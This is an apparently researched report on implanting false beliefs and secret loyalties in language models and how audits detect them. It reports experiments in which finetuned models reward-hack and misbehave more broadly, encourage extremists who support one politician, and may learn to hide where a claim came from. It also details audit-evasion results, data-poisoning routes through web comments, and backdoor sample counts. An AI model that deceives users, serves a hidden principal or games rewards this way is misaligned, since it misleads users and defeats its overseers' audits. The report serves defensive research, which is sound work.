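| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, if the model applies it |
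| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The reasoning test included practical tasks and rough estimates. For the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues asked for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. A model that has learned the claim should budget for ovens that run at 450°F and wear out sooner. Another language model classified each answer as consistent with the false claim or with the truth. Models given the false claims through SDF or prompting applied them widely, though they applied the egregious ones less. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to apply the claims. The SDF models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean after training only on English documents.

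These rates may slightly overstate the method's effectiveness. The judge skipped ambiguous answers. The original model already tended to favour the false version of events after the cutoff, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime. The rates for open questions about those events also exclude refusals, which made up 20% of the finetuned model's responses and 50% of the original's.

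The researchers challenged the models in three ways. They told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. For most facts, models trained with SDF kept the false belief through all three challenges, while prompted models often abandoned it.

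One of the false claims reversed the result of a real vote. In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion rights from the state constitution, but in the false version it passed by 52% to 48%. When challenged repeatedly, the SDF model kept defending the false result and credited high turnout in conservative rural counties. The prompted model also defended it at first, but eventually apologised for the contradictions in its account. In another test, the researchers asked it what was false in its earlier answer, and it gave the correct result.

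Slocum and colleagues also implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, hardly changed its belief in them, and its reasoning switched between the implanted claim and the true one in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript, Qwen noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. Across several model families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. These models may not have been trained to question their own beliefs, so the result may not hold for future models that are.

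The researchers tested the models' activations with truth probes. A truth probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights chosen to make the sum high for true statements and low for false ones. They set the weights using 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied the probe to the implanted claims. It classed all but the most egregious claims as true, and the real facts they replaced as false. But prompted models also passed this test, and they gave up their claims when argued with. A claim that a standard probe classes as true may therefore not be a lasting belief.

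A stricter probe by Slocum and colleagues detected more of the false facts. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model with 8 billion weights and added 20 topics they had not implanted. To classify each of the 60, they trained a probe on the other 59. It recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. An auditor could not easily repeat this experiment, because the probe was trained on other facts that the researchers had implanted and labelled themselves. A distinct signature also does not prove that the model "knows" a claim is false. The probe relied partly on how normal or surprising a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

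Slocum and colleagues split each story into single-sentence edits for AlphaEdit, which often installed one consequence of a claim without the others. Adding more rewordings of each edit didn't consistently help. One reason for the poor results is that the key AlphaEdit uses for a subject also carries information about the words before it. A bare edit such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but a longer sentence adds extra context to the key. Given these results, the 90% that Chen and colleagues report for ROME in an earlier attack study is good evidence that a model will repeat a false claim when asked about it, but not that it will act on the claim elsewhere.

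Researchers designed editing for single associations, but these tests used it to implant whole stories. An attacker may need only a single association to implant a false fact like PoisonGPT's. Han and colleagues found that editing outperformed finetuning on every measure they used, but they finetuned a single layer on the false statements themselves, rather than training on thousands of varied documents.

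### Why variety helps and absurd claims stay brittle

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. In the least varied set, every document paraphrased the same description. This hardly affected answers to direct questions but made performance on the indirect tests much worse. Performance on those tests improved greatly as the documents became more varied.

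A likely reason is that a model can learn to predict paraphrases by memorising a few sentences about cakes. If the claim appears in recipes, oven manuals and safety guides, memorised wording helps less, and training favours a change that affects baking temperatures wherever they are mentioned. The size of the change seems to matter less than the training text. Even rank-1 adapters implanted strong beliefs after ten passes through the documents, although a LoRA adapter usually changes many weight matrices at once, while a model edit changes only one or a few.

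Plausible claims were much easier to implant. The probability that the model gave to the false answer before finetuning accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. The model's own plausibility ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, predicted success less well. Absurd claims also needed more distinct documents. When Slocum and colleagues repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using 40,000 different ones, belief in one egregious fact fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in more plausible claims did not fall.

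An absurd claim conflicts with much of what a model already knows, and finetuning on synthetic documents changes only some of that knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly marked it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The model presumably found the error using physics knowledge that the finetuning had left intact. An attacker who wants to mislead people would more likely choose a plausible claim about an obscure subject. SDF works best on such claims, and the stricter probe does worst on them.

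### Side effects that could betray an implant

A model trained on thousands of documents about one subject tends to bring it up. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained with the simplest form of SDF mentioned the implanted topic much more often than the original model did. After they implanted a false account of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, the drug could appear in answers about how regulators assess treatments for rare diseases, or in advice about careers in health policy. Models could sometimes name the topic when told that they had recently learned something false. They named it about as often when told that they had learned something true, so they probably named it because it was prominent, not because they recognised it as false.

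Asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often exposed the implanted fact. This worked because the synthetic documents repeatedly described their claims as surprising, so the question would be less useful for models trained on more soberly written documents. Mixing in ordinary text and changing the training format made models mention the fact unprompted much less often and weakened their belief in it only a little, though they still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did. The training also leaves traces in a model's activations, even when the model processes unrelated text.

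SDF can also cause damage unrelated to the implanted topic. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) describe "reality drift", in which SDF makes a model treat invented things in general as real. They gave models an unfinished text such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "real". The original Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real, and Harry Potter 1%. After SDF, these figures rose to 53% and 55%. The average gap in probability between real and made-up names shrank from 87 percentage points to 31. The models' preferences between pairs of options also became much less consistent.

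Nutter and colleagues got these figures from models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion, but saw the same pattern with five false facts. SDF scored 93 out of 100 for belief in those facts, while a different training procedure scored 82 but avoided 73% of the drift on made-up names. In a test on the models with hidden behaviours, one of the precautions that Slocum and colleagues use also cut average belief in made-up things from 59% to 28%. Someone who implants knowledge carefully can therefore avoid much of this damage, though the implant will usually be weaker.

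Training on false facts can also make it harder for a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones in general. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe initially gave simple truths an average probability of 0.90 and simple falsehoods 0.02, a gap of 0.88. After training on one of three false claims, including an absurd set of cake-baking instructions, the gap fell to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on neutral dialogues left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75. A smaller gap may therefore mean only that someone finetuned the model on unusual text. Measures like this could give an auditor a reason to look more closely, but they don't identify which fact to check.

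### How far an implanted belief spreads

The bakery budget shows that an implanted belief can affect answers to questions several steps away, but it does not always do so. The same experiments with Llama models measured how far belief in a false claim carried over to statements that the claim made more likely. In a model with 3 billion weights, training on the cake documents raised the probe's probability for the false claim by 0.53 and for related statements by 0.27. In the 8-billion-weight model, the probability rose by 0.38 for the claim but did not rise for related statements. Belief in another false claim, that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are, did spread to related statements in the larger model. Each set had only 20 related statements, so the differences between claims are uncertain.

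Opinions seem to spread less than facts when taught through documents. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes SDF on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in its behaviour on practical tasks. This appears inconsistent with the results of Slocum and colleagues. The difference may be because a maintenance budget depends arithmetically on oven temperature, whereas a critical account of factory farming does not determine how to carry out some other task. In the same study, training on political conversations affected behaviour more readily than training on documents did, so sample conversations might be a better way to give a model a slant.

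An implanted belief can also pass the usual tests and then have the wrong effect on later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. Models that learn to do this sometimes start to behave badly in other ways. Telling the model during training that such hacking is acceptable can prevent this other bad behavior. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by using about 56,000 synthetic documents to implant the idea that hacking is acceptable beforehand.

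The implant worked by the standard tests. Llama 3.3 70B described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea in related contexts and held to it in debate. The researchers then trained it on coding problems that it could pass by cheating. Its scores for misbehaviour on other tests ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. The implanted belief therefore failed to protect the model and apparently made its misbehaviour worse. But when the documents linked reward hacking to ethical views that the model had not connected with it before, the later training did bring out those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF is better at creating new associations than at overriding old ones. Someone who covertly alters a model early in the supply chain may therefore be unable to predict how it will behave after another company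 finetunes it.

### False beliefs supplied in the prompt

Ordinary SDF needs a new round of training for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim put in a labelled part of its system prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, and put each document's fact in that part of the prompt before the document. They then used the same part of the prompt to give the model facts it had never seen. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

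By that standard, the original model believed the claims 9% of the time on simple questions. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 to 86%. On some indirect questions, the trained model did nearly as well as models trained separately on each fact. It was clearly weaker under pressure. In one test, it gave up the claim more often than ordinary SDF models did when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite.

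Sutradhar and Roger improved the results by rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt. They point out that this may have taught the model only to conceal where the claim came from, since the reward was nearly the same as their measure of belief. All the models they tested had 27 billion weights or fewer.

A model of this kind would split the evidence between its weights and its prompt. An operator could change the false claim every day without further training, and someone who examined only the weights would find a general tendency to accept claims in a certain format but no particular falsehood. The falsehood would be readable text in the prompt, so anyone with access to the full prompt could find and remove it.

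### Why researchers do this, and whether they should

Most of this research aims to make AI safer. Researchers implant beliefs to build model organisms, which are models with known hidden behaviours that auditors use to test their methods. Sutradhar and Roger list several other uses. If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, implanting the belief that it is not being tested might reveal how it behaves otherwise. A false belief can also help create a honeypot, a situation arranged so that a model with bad aims will do something its overseers can detect. Developers could also replace a model's dangerous knowledge, for instance about virology, with plausible errors.

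The implanted content need not be false. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their own model spec, before the finetuning meant to make them behave well. Two models with identical finetuning could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents described. The method is similar to the one used to implant the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F, but here the developer is willing to publish what it teaches the model.

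When SDF appeared in 2025, one alignment researcher argued publicly that misleading models this way was generally a bad idea. He expected it to set developers and models against each other and make models more suspicious. He also thought the beliefs would be brittle, like those of Soviet party members who could recite *Pravda* without really believing it. He accepted that pretraining data inevitably contain lies, but argued that models should be able to trust finetuning because developers use it to tell them what they want.

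One of the method's developers agreed that the first two concerns apply to widely deployed models, but not to models used only for research. He recommended telling deployed models that their training included some false information, without saying which. He compared this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course contains a few deliberate errors, meant to thwart anyone who wants to build a weapon. He thought few students would feel betrayed or stop trusting the professor about other things.

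The critic was not reassured, because a model that learns that its developers sometimes lie in finetuning has reason to doubt everything it learned there. He also questioned whether anyone could keep research and deployment separate, since many safety experiments work only if the model mistakes them for real use. The developer conceded some uncertainty about this, because a deployed model might suspect that it is in an experiment.

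Later experiments support the critic's claim that implanted facts are brittle when they are absurd, but not when they are plausible. They also show that disclosure has limits. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article explaining SDF before implanting false facts in the model, and in another test put the article in the system prompt. Neither reduced belief in the implanted facts. A general warning may make the practice more honest, but the model will probably still give the false answers. Warning the model also doesn't help users, such as a patient asking about a drug's side effects, unless the developer warns them too.

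## Experiments that implant a hidden loyalty

An auditor can't check a preference against a reliable source, as they could a false fact, because a preference has no correct answer. A model that favours one supplier may get every fact about that supplier right and still recommend it too often, and each recommendation may look reasonable by itself. To implant a preference, a finetuner has to change what the model does when several answers are defensible, or when it would normally refuse. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger implanted a loyalty to one politician in small models. Their black-box audits exposed the loyalty only when the auditor already knew whom it served, although a quick inspection of the training data revealed it.

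### From a fact to a goal

The simplest preferences are only slightly more complicated than facts. For example, a finetuner could train a model to name one company's product whenever a user asks for a recommendation, without teaching it why. A fuller loyalty is harder to teach because the finetuner supplies a goal and the model has to work out which actions serve it. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, such a model needs knowledge of its principal and what the principal wants, and it must be able to recognize opportunities in a conversation, judge the risk of discovery and choose a suitable action. Synthetic documents could probably teach a model about its principal, but recognizing opportunities and judging risks are skills that the model would probably need to have already.

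Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, compare loyalties along two dimensions, which *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. A coding model with a narrow loyalty might behave normally until its input contains a particular password, while a model with a broad one looks for a chance to help its principal in every conversation. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do. A narrow model might always insert the same security flaw into a program, while a broad one might soften a report in one conversation and give a rival bad advice in another.

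A hidden loyalty can have a narrow trigger and a broad goal. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes a loyalty that needs a password to activate but then pursues an open-ended goal, such as advancing one person's interests and passing the same loyalty on to other powerful AI systems.

The models that Lamerton and Roger trained have a fairly narrow loyalty, both in when it activates and in how the model responds. It activates when a user has extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, which is a looser condition than a password, but the model always responds by encouraging the user to act.

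### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested their three sizes of finetuned Qwen-2.5 on three sets of new conversations. In the first set, a user with extreme intent wanted to help the politician, so the loyalty should appear. In the second, the conversations concerned the same politician but the user had no extreme intent. In the third, the user had extreme intent but supported a different politician. A language model that had not helped produce the training data wrote the test conversations, so the finetuned models were less likely to be only recognising a familiar style.

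The activation rate is the share of conversations in the first set where the loyalty appeared. Activation selectivity is the share of conversations in the second set where it did not appear, and principal selectivity is the same share for the third set.

| Model | Activation rate | Activation selectivity | Principal selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
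| 32 billion | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion, trained only on examples of the loyalty | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

Another language model judged whether the loyalty had appeared. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and all five errors were false alarms, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower than reported. The three main models hardly changed in everyday conversation.

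The selectivity figures help distinguish loyalty to the principal from a broader tendency to encourage extremism. The model in the last row had seen no examples of conversations in which it should behave normally. It also encouraged extreme users who supported other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the principal, and 39% of extreme users who opposed the principal. It seems to have learned to go along with extremism about a certain sort of politician. The main models made this mistake far less often, so "loyalty" describes them better.

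Even their small error rates could matter in use. If 100 moderate supporters wrote to the largest model for every extreme one, at the measured rates it would wrongly encourage two or three of the moderates, and would encourage the extremist seven times in ten. Most of the people who saw the behaviour would be users it wasn't meant for, and one of them might report it. The error rate in real use is probably lower, because the test conversations deliberately resembled the ones that should activate the loyalty.

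### What the audits found

Lamerton and Roger used two kinds of black-box audit. The first used five static methods, with prompts written in advance: asking the model directly about its loyalty, supplying the opening words of its answer, supplying the opening words of its private notes, dropping the chat format so that it continued a text, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. They collected 30 answers per model from each method at each level of auditor knowledge. The second used Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic in which a language model plays the user over several turns and tries to bring out bad behaviour. They ran 20 Petri conversations per model at each level.

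| What the auditor knows | Highest rate for any static method | All five static methods together | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| What activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| Whom it serves, but not what activates it | 17% | 3–6% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
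| Both | 33% | 5–17% | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of conversations |

These figures are for the three main models. The 17% is five of 30 answers, all from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly. With 150 static answers per model at each level, a true rate of about 2% could produce a result of zero.

A model that rarely reveals its loyalty in a single answer may still reveal it to an auditor who asks many times. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of exposing the loyalty, 100 answers would expose it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. Recognising the right answer is harder, because models questioned this way often invent hidden loyalties to go along with the question. Lamerton and Roger therefore counted an answer only if it matched the real principal, activation condition and behaviour. Their automated judge had all of these details, yet 35 of the 106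 answers it flagged were false alarms. A real auditor would have to sort true confessions from invented ones without knowing the details.

More surprisingly, the static methods found nothing even when the auditor knew what activates the loyalty. One likely reason is that most of the prompts asked the model to describe its loyalty and did not recreate a situation that would bring it out. Finetuning on sample conversations may teach a model a behaviour without enabling it to report that behaviour. The experiments in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) used models from AuditBench, a collection of test models that includes one with a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They used only models taught through synthetic documents, because those models can describe their own hidden behaviour. So a model that does not confess its loyalty may be unable to report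 it, whether or not it would hide it if it could. Petri could recreate the right kind of situation, but without the principal's name it had to guess which politician the extreme user should support.

### Why untrained models can look loyal

When Petri had full information, it played an angry supporter of the politician. The supporter wanted to take drastic action and kept asking for help. The finetuned model with 1.5 billion weights gave loyal-looking answers in 8 of 20 conversations. The original model, which had no loyalty, gave them in 14 of 20.

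In an earlier write-up, Lamerton and Roger explain that the loyal behaviour is helping a user with a request, which less capable models often do for anyone who presses them. They also suspect that the finetuning made the models better behaved in other situations, because it included examples of refusing. Each model had only 20 conversations, so the difference between the two could be chance. But an auditor who saw only the finetuned model's answers could not have told whether those answers came from a loyalty or from weak safeguards.

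A loyal-looking answer is therefore useful evidence only in comparison with other answers. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed Petri audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four measures of harmful behaviour. It also stood out with the static methods, where 18% of answers exposed a loyalty to the real principal and 4% to 8% appeared to expose one to each of the others. When Petri was given the politician's name but not what activates the loyalty, the comparison no longer identified the real principal.

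### Finding the loyalty in the training data

Inspecting the data worked much better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models with 7 billion weights, mixing in ordinary conversations so that the loyalty examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations that should activate it. Static methods exposed it in at most one answer in 30, even when the auditor knew the principal.

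They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how concerning each was as training data. The instructions did not mention loyalty.

| Share of loyalty examples in the data | Conversations given the highest concern rating | Loyalty examples among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Dilution made each warning less reliable, mostly because there were fewer loyalty examples to find. The monitor raised two false alarms in every sample and seems to have given its highest rating to around 40% of the loyalty examples present. A rough projection from these tiny numbers is that if only one conversation in 1,000 were a loyalty example, about one in 50 of those with the highest rating would be genuine. A reviewer could read 50 conversations in an afternoon. In their earlier write-up, Lamerton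 and Roger argue that a single example should be enough to start a full investigation, because nobody has an innocent reason to train an assistant to help plan political violence.

Lamerton and Roger's argument works because these examples were so blatant. To teach a loyalty to a drug company, a finetuner might need only conversations in which an assistant recommends one of its drugs, and a reviewer who read one would have little reason to object. They also point out that other researchers have passed traits to models through seemingly unrelated data. The reviewer also has to see the real data, and a company that biases its own model could show an auditor a different set.

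In the dilution experiment, each model processed loyalty examples about 48,000 times, and only the amount of ordinary data changed. The ordinary data did not remove the loyalty, but the experiment also doesn't show that a small number of examples is enough. A loyalty of this kind seems to need many examples, whereas teaching a fixed response to a fixed phrase took fewer than 900 under the same training setup. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that an attacker who needs more examples also gives a data filter more chances to catch one. That seems right for loyalties taught through recognisable examples.

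### How far the results extend

The loyalty was more fragile than a 70% activation rate suggests. It appeared less often in Petri's conversations, even when Petri had full information about it. With the diluted models, it appeared in only three of 300 conversations. Some of the detection rates may therefore be low because the loyalty didn't carry over to unfamiliar conversations. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could close this gap. That would make the loyalty more useful to its principal but also give an auditor more chances to see it.

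Nobody has yet established how broad a trained loyalty can be. Lamerton and Kwon list this among their current research questions in *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page from the research training programme MATS. In *Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs*, further training gave the smallest model a wider range of loyal actions. Static methods still found nothing until the auditor knew the principal, and then they succeeded 10% to 19% of the time.

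The models were also small, and it is hard to predict what would happen in larger ones. The activation rate was the same at all three sizes, but when the auditor had full information, the static methods exposed the loyalty in 17% of answers from the largest model and 5% from the smallest. Larger models might be better at describing what they have learned, which would help auditors until models also became better at concealing it.

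Lamerton and Roger did not look at the models' weights or activations, but they suggest that methods that do might succeed. *LoyalLens*, a project from a July 2026 research sprint, made an early attempt by comparing the activations of a loyal model with those of a control model whose training data differed only in about 120 tokens of the answers. A simple probe told the two apart perfectly, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. In another test, the loyal model did not favour its principal more when the principal had more at stake, so it had apparently learned to like the principal without treating the principal's interests as a reason to act.

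A real auditor would not have such a closely matched control, and a probe made for one principal did not work for another. Success on one test model may also be weak evidence of success on others. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied four such methods and found that their success depended strongly on how researchers had trained the test models.

Another approach needs only the suspect model's answers and some other model that can calculate probabilities. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a base model two descriptions of an assistant, A and B, and calculated how probable each made an answer x to a question q:

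Λ(x) = log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q)

A positive value favours description A. In one test, A was an assistant that secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so, and B was an ordinary assistant. The answers all looked harmless. When the scores were added up over 30 answers, a set from the secretly harmful assistant scored higher than a set from the ordinary one 94% of the time. GPT-4.1, asked which assistant had written the answers, was right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A base model from a different developer did nearly as well as the one from the suspect model's own family.

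This might let an auditor test many possible principals with little effort, by changing the name in the description. But Amram created the hidden intentions with a system prompt that was present for every answer. A narrow loyalty finetuned into the weights changes ordinary answers very little, so the auditor may have much less to detect. The auditor also still needs a hypothesis to put in the description.

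### Whether defenders have the advantage

One reason for optimism is that a loyalty has to be to somebody, so an auditor could test for each possible principal in turn. Kwon and colleagues argue that this gives defenders an advantage they lack against misbehaviour that emerges by accident, which could take almost any form. One researcher who shares this view estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals for the most advanced models, mostly political leaders and heads of AI companies. Including every insider with access to the training systems would raise the number to between 500 and 2,000.

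Lamerton and Roger propose an audit that runs about 20 conversations for every combination of a possible principal and a possible activation condition. If there were 20 conditions, this would take 10,000 conversations for 25 principals and 800,000 for 2,000 principals. They consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a moderately long list of possibilities. The conditions are the bigger difficulty, because a finetuner can always invent a new one, and in their experiments testing the right name without the right condition was not enough to identify the principal. The list of principals is also short only for attacks on leading models by people who want political power, since for a shopping assistant or a medical chatbot it includes every company with something to sell.

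Defenders have other advantages. A single attacker is unlikely to corrupt every major developer's models, so a customer can ask several of them the same question and compare the answers. This should work well against a broad loyalty, but it would reveal a narrow one only if the question happened to activate it. A loyalty meant to last also has to survive when the model is replaced. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a loyal model can pass on its loyalty only by interfering with its successor's development, and a company can watch its training systems closely for that.

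Banerjee and Aarne are much less satisfied with current defences. They consider all four types significantly underdeveloped: securing the computers used for training, auditing the data, auditing the model and monitoring it in use. They doubt that market incentives alone will fund the necessary work. They also judge that current models lack the awareness and intelligence to scheme on an attacker's behalf, so they see the broadest loyalties as a worry for the near future.

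Forethought guessed in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models. The results for narrow loyalties are evidence against this. But Forethought was mainly concerned with models that pursue a hidden goal all the time, and a present-day model that did so would probably reveal its goal in some situation. A narrow loyalty avoids detection mostly by staying inactive, so the model doesn't need to be good at deception.

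Much of the disagreement arises because people have different defenders in mind. The optimistic arguments apply to a large developer that wants to catch an intruder and has its own training data, earlier versions of the model and full access to its activations. Forethought thinks such a developer would have a strong advantage if it kept tamper-proof records of all its training data, but would eventually fail if it relied only on auditing the finished model. It also suspects that leading AI companies cannot yet reliably stop someone from swapping a deployed model for an altered one. The optimistic arguments are much weaker for a business that downloads someone else's finetune, or when the company that holds the training data is itself hiding the loyalty.

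## How implantation compares with data poisoning and backdoors

Covert implantation, data poisoning and backdoors overlap because the first term describes an attack's secrecy, the second its route into the model, and the third the conditions under which the behaviour appears. For example, a medical model might give a wrong dose only when the prompt contains a certain hospital's name. This behaviour is a backdoor, and it is also an implanted falsehood if a company secretly finetuned it into the model, or the result of data poisoning if a contractor slipped the examples into the company's training data.

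The table compares a typical case of implantation (a false fact finetuned into a model, with no trigger), data poisoning (text planted where a developer will collect it) and a backdoor (a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed response).

| Question | Implanted false fact | Data poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What access does it take? | The weights, or an account with a finetuning service | A way to get text into someone else's training data | Either of these |
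| How much data? | Often 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents; a model edit needs only the fact | About 250 documents for a simple trigger; about 2,000 articles for a small rise in medical falsehoods | A few hundred examples |
| Does it need a trigger? | No, a relevant question is enough | No, but it can install one | Yes, by definition |
| Would ordinary users see it? | Yes, if they ask about the subject, though few would recognise it | Depends on the content | Rarely, unless they happen on the trigger |
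| Does later training remove it? | Training on the truth restores the answer, but not always the decisions based on it | Clean training weakens it, by amounts that vary a lot | Ordinary safety training often fails; specialised methods usually work in tests |
| What could catch it? | Questions on the right subject, a reference source, the original model, the finetuning data | Filters and records of the training data | Trigger scanners, the original model, monitoring of activations |

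### Access to the model or to its data

A finetuner can test the finished model and retrain it until it behaves as intended. A poisoner doesn't need access to the model, but has to plant text and hope that a developer collects it, that filters don't remove it, and that later training doesn't erase its effect. Either method can create a backdoor. Forethought points out that an attacker who can swap a company's deployed model for a finetuned copy doesn't need to poison anything.

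Poisoning has probably already happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. One person did this alone, but the attack did not implant a false belief.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would reach a training set if an attacker posted it in website comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then put poisoned comments into saved copies of such pages and ran the copies through the usual processing. About 72% of the comments survived the step that extracts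 text from a page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At one success in about 750 attempts, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this. It would still be far more conspicuous than finetuning an open model in private. Their comments also averaged under 40 words, much shorter than the documents in the experiments that produced the figure of 250, so an attacker might need more than 250 poisoned pages.

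### How much data it takes

Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage or the absolute number of poisoned documents matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave larger models proportionally more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each was a snippet of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. If the attack works, the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

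Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, while attacks with 100 documents failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet they worked about equally well on both.

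A near-constant number of poisoned documents matters because training sets keep growing. An earlier study assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the data. With documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, that would be about 7,000 documents for their smallest model, 155,000 for their largest, and millions for a current commercial model. If 250 documents are enough at any size, a larger training set gives the attacker more places to plant them and the defender more text to search. The experiments stop at 13 billion weights, so applying the number to the largest models is an extrapolation.

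The payload was also very simple. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without first finetuning the model. They found the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when they finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the finetuning experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But all of these attacks train one kind of response to one phrase, and none implanted a false belief or a loyalty. The figure of 250 is therefore not an estimate of how many documents it takes to implant a false belief in a large model.

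Later work has complicated the finding even for simple triggers. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes finetuning Qwen3-8B to answer a user called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the effect needed about 500 poisoned ones and disappeared at 400, and this minimum seems to depend on batch size. Clean data could also strengthen the effect. Without any, even 100,000 poisoned examples produced German at most 4% of the time. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during pretraining and with model size. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore near-constant for particular training setups, but can change between them.

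Implanting a false fact likely takes more documents than implanting a trigger. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no clean text trains the model to respond to it differently. Documents that implant a false claim about vaccines, however, have to outweigh the other training text about vaccines.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied this harder case. They replaced part of The Pile, a public training dataset, with machine-written medical misinformation that contained no trigger, and trained models with 1.3 and 4 billion weights on the result. They then gave the models short openings, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages for medical harm. According to their supplement, most of the smaller models trained on data that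 was 0.5% or 1% poison, which is a large dose. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the finding that a much smaller dose, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, raised harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles this took cost $5 to generate.

The poisoned models matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. A rise of 4.8% is a weak effect compared with a trigger that works almost every time, but it applies to everyone who asks about vaccines, so a poisoner who wants to shift what the public hears might prefer it.

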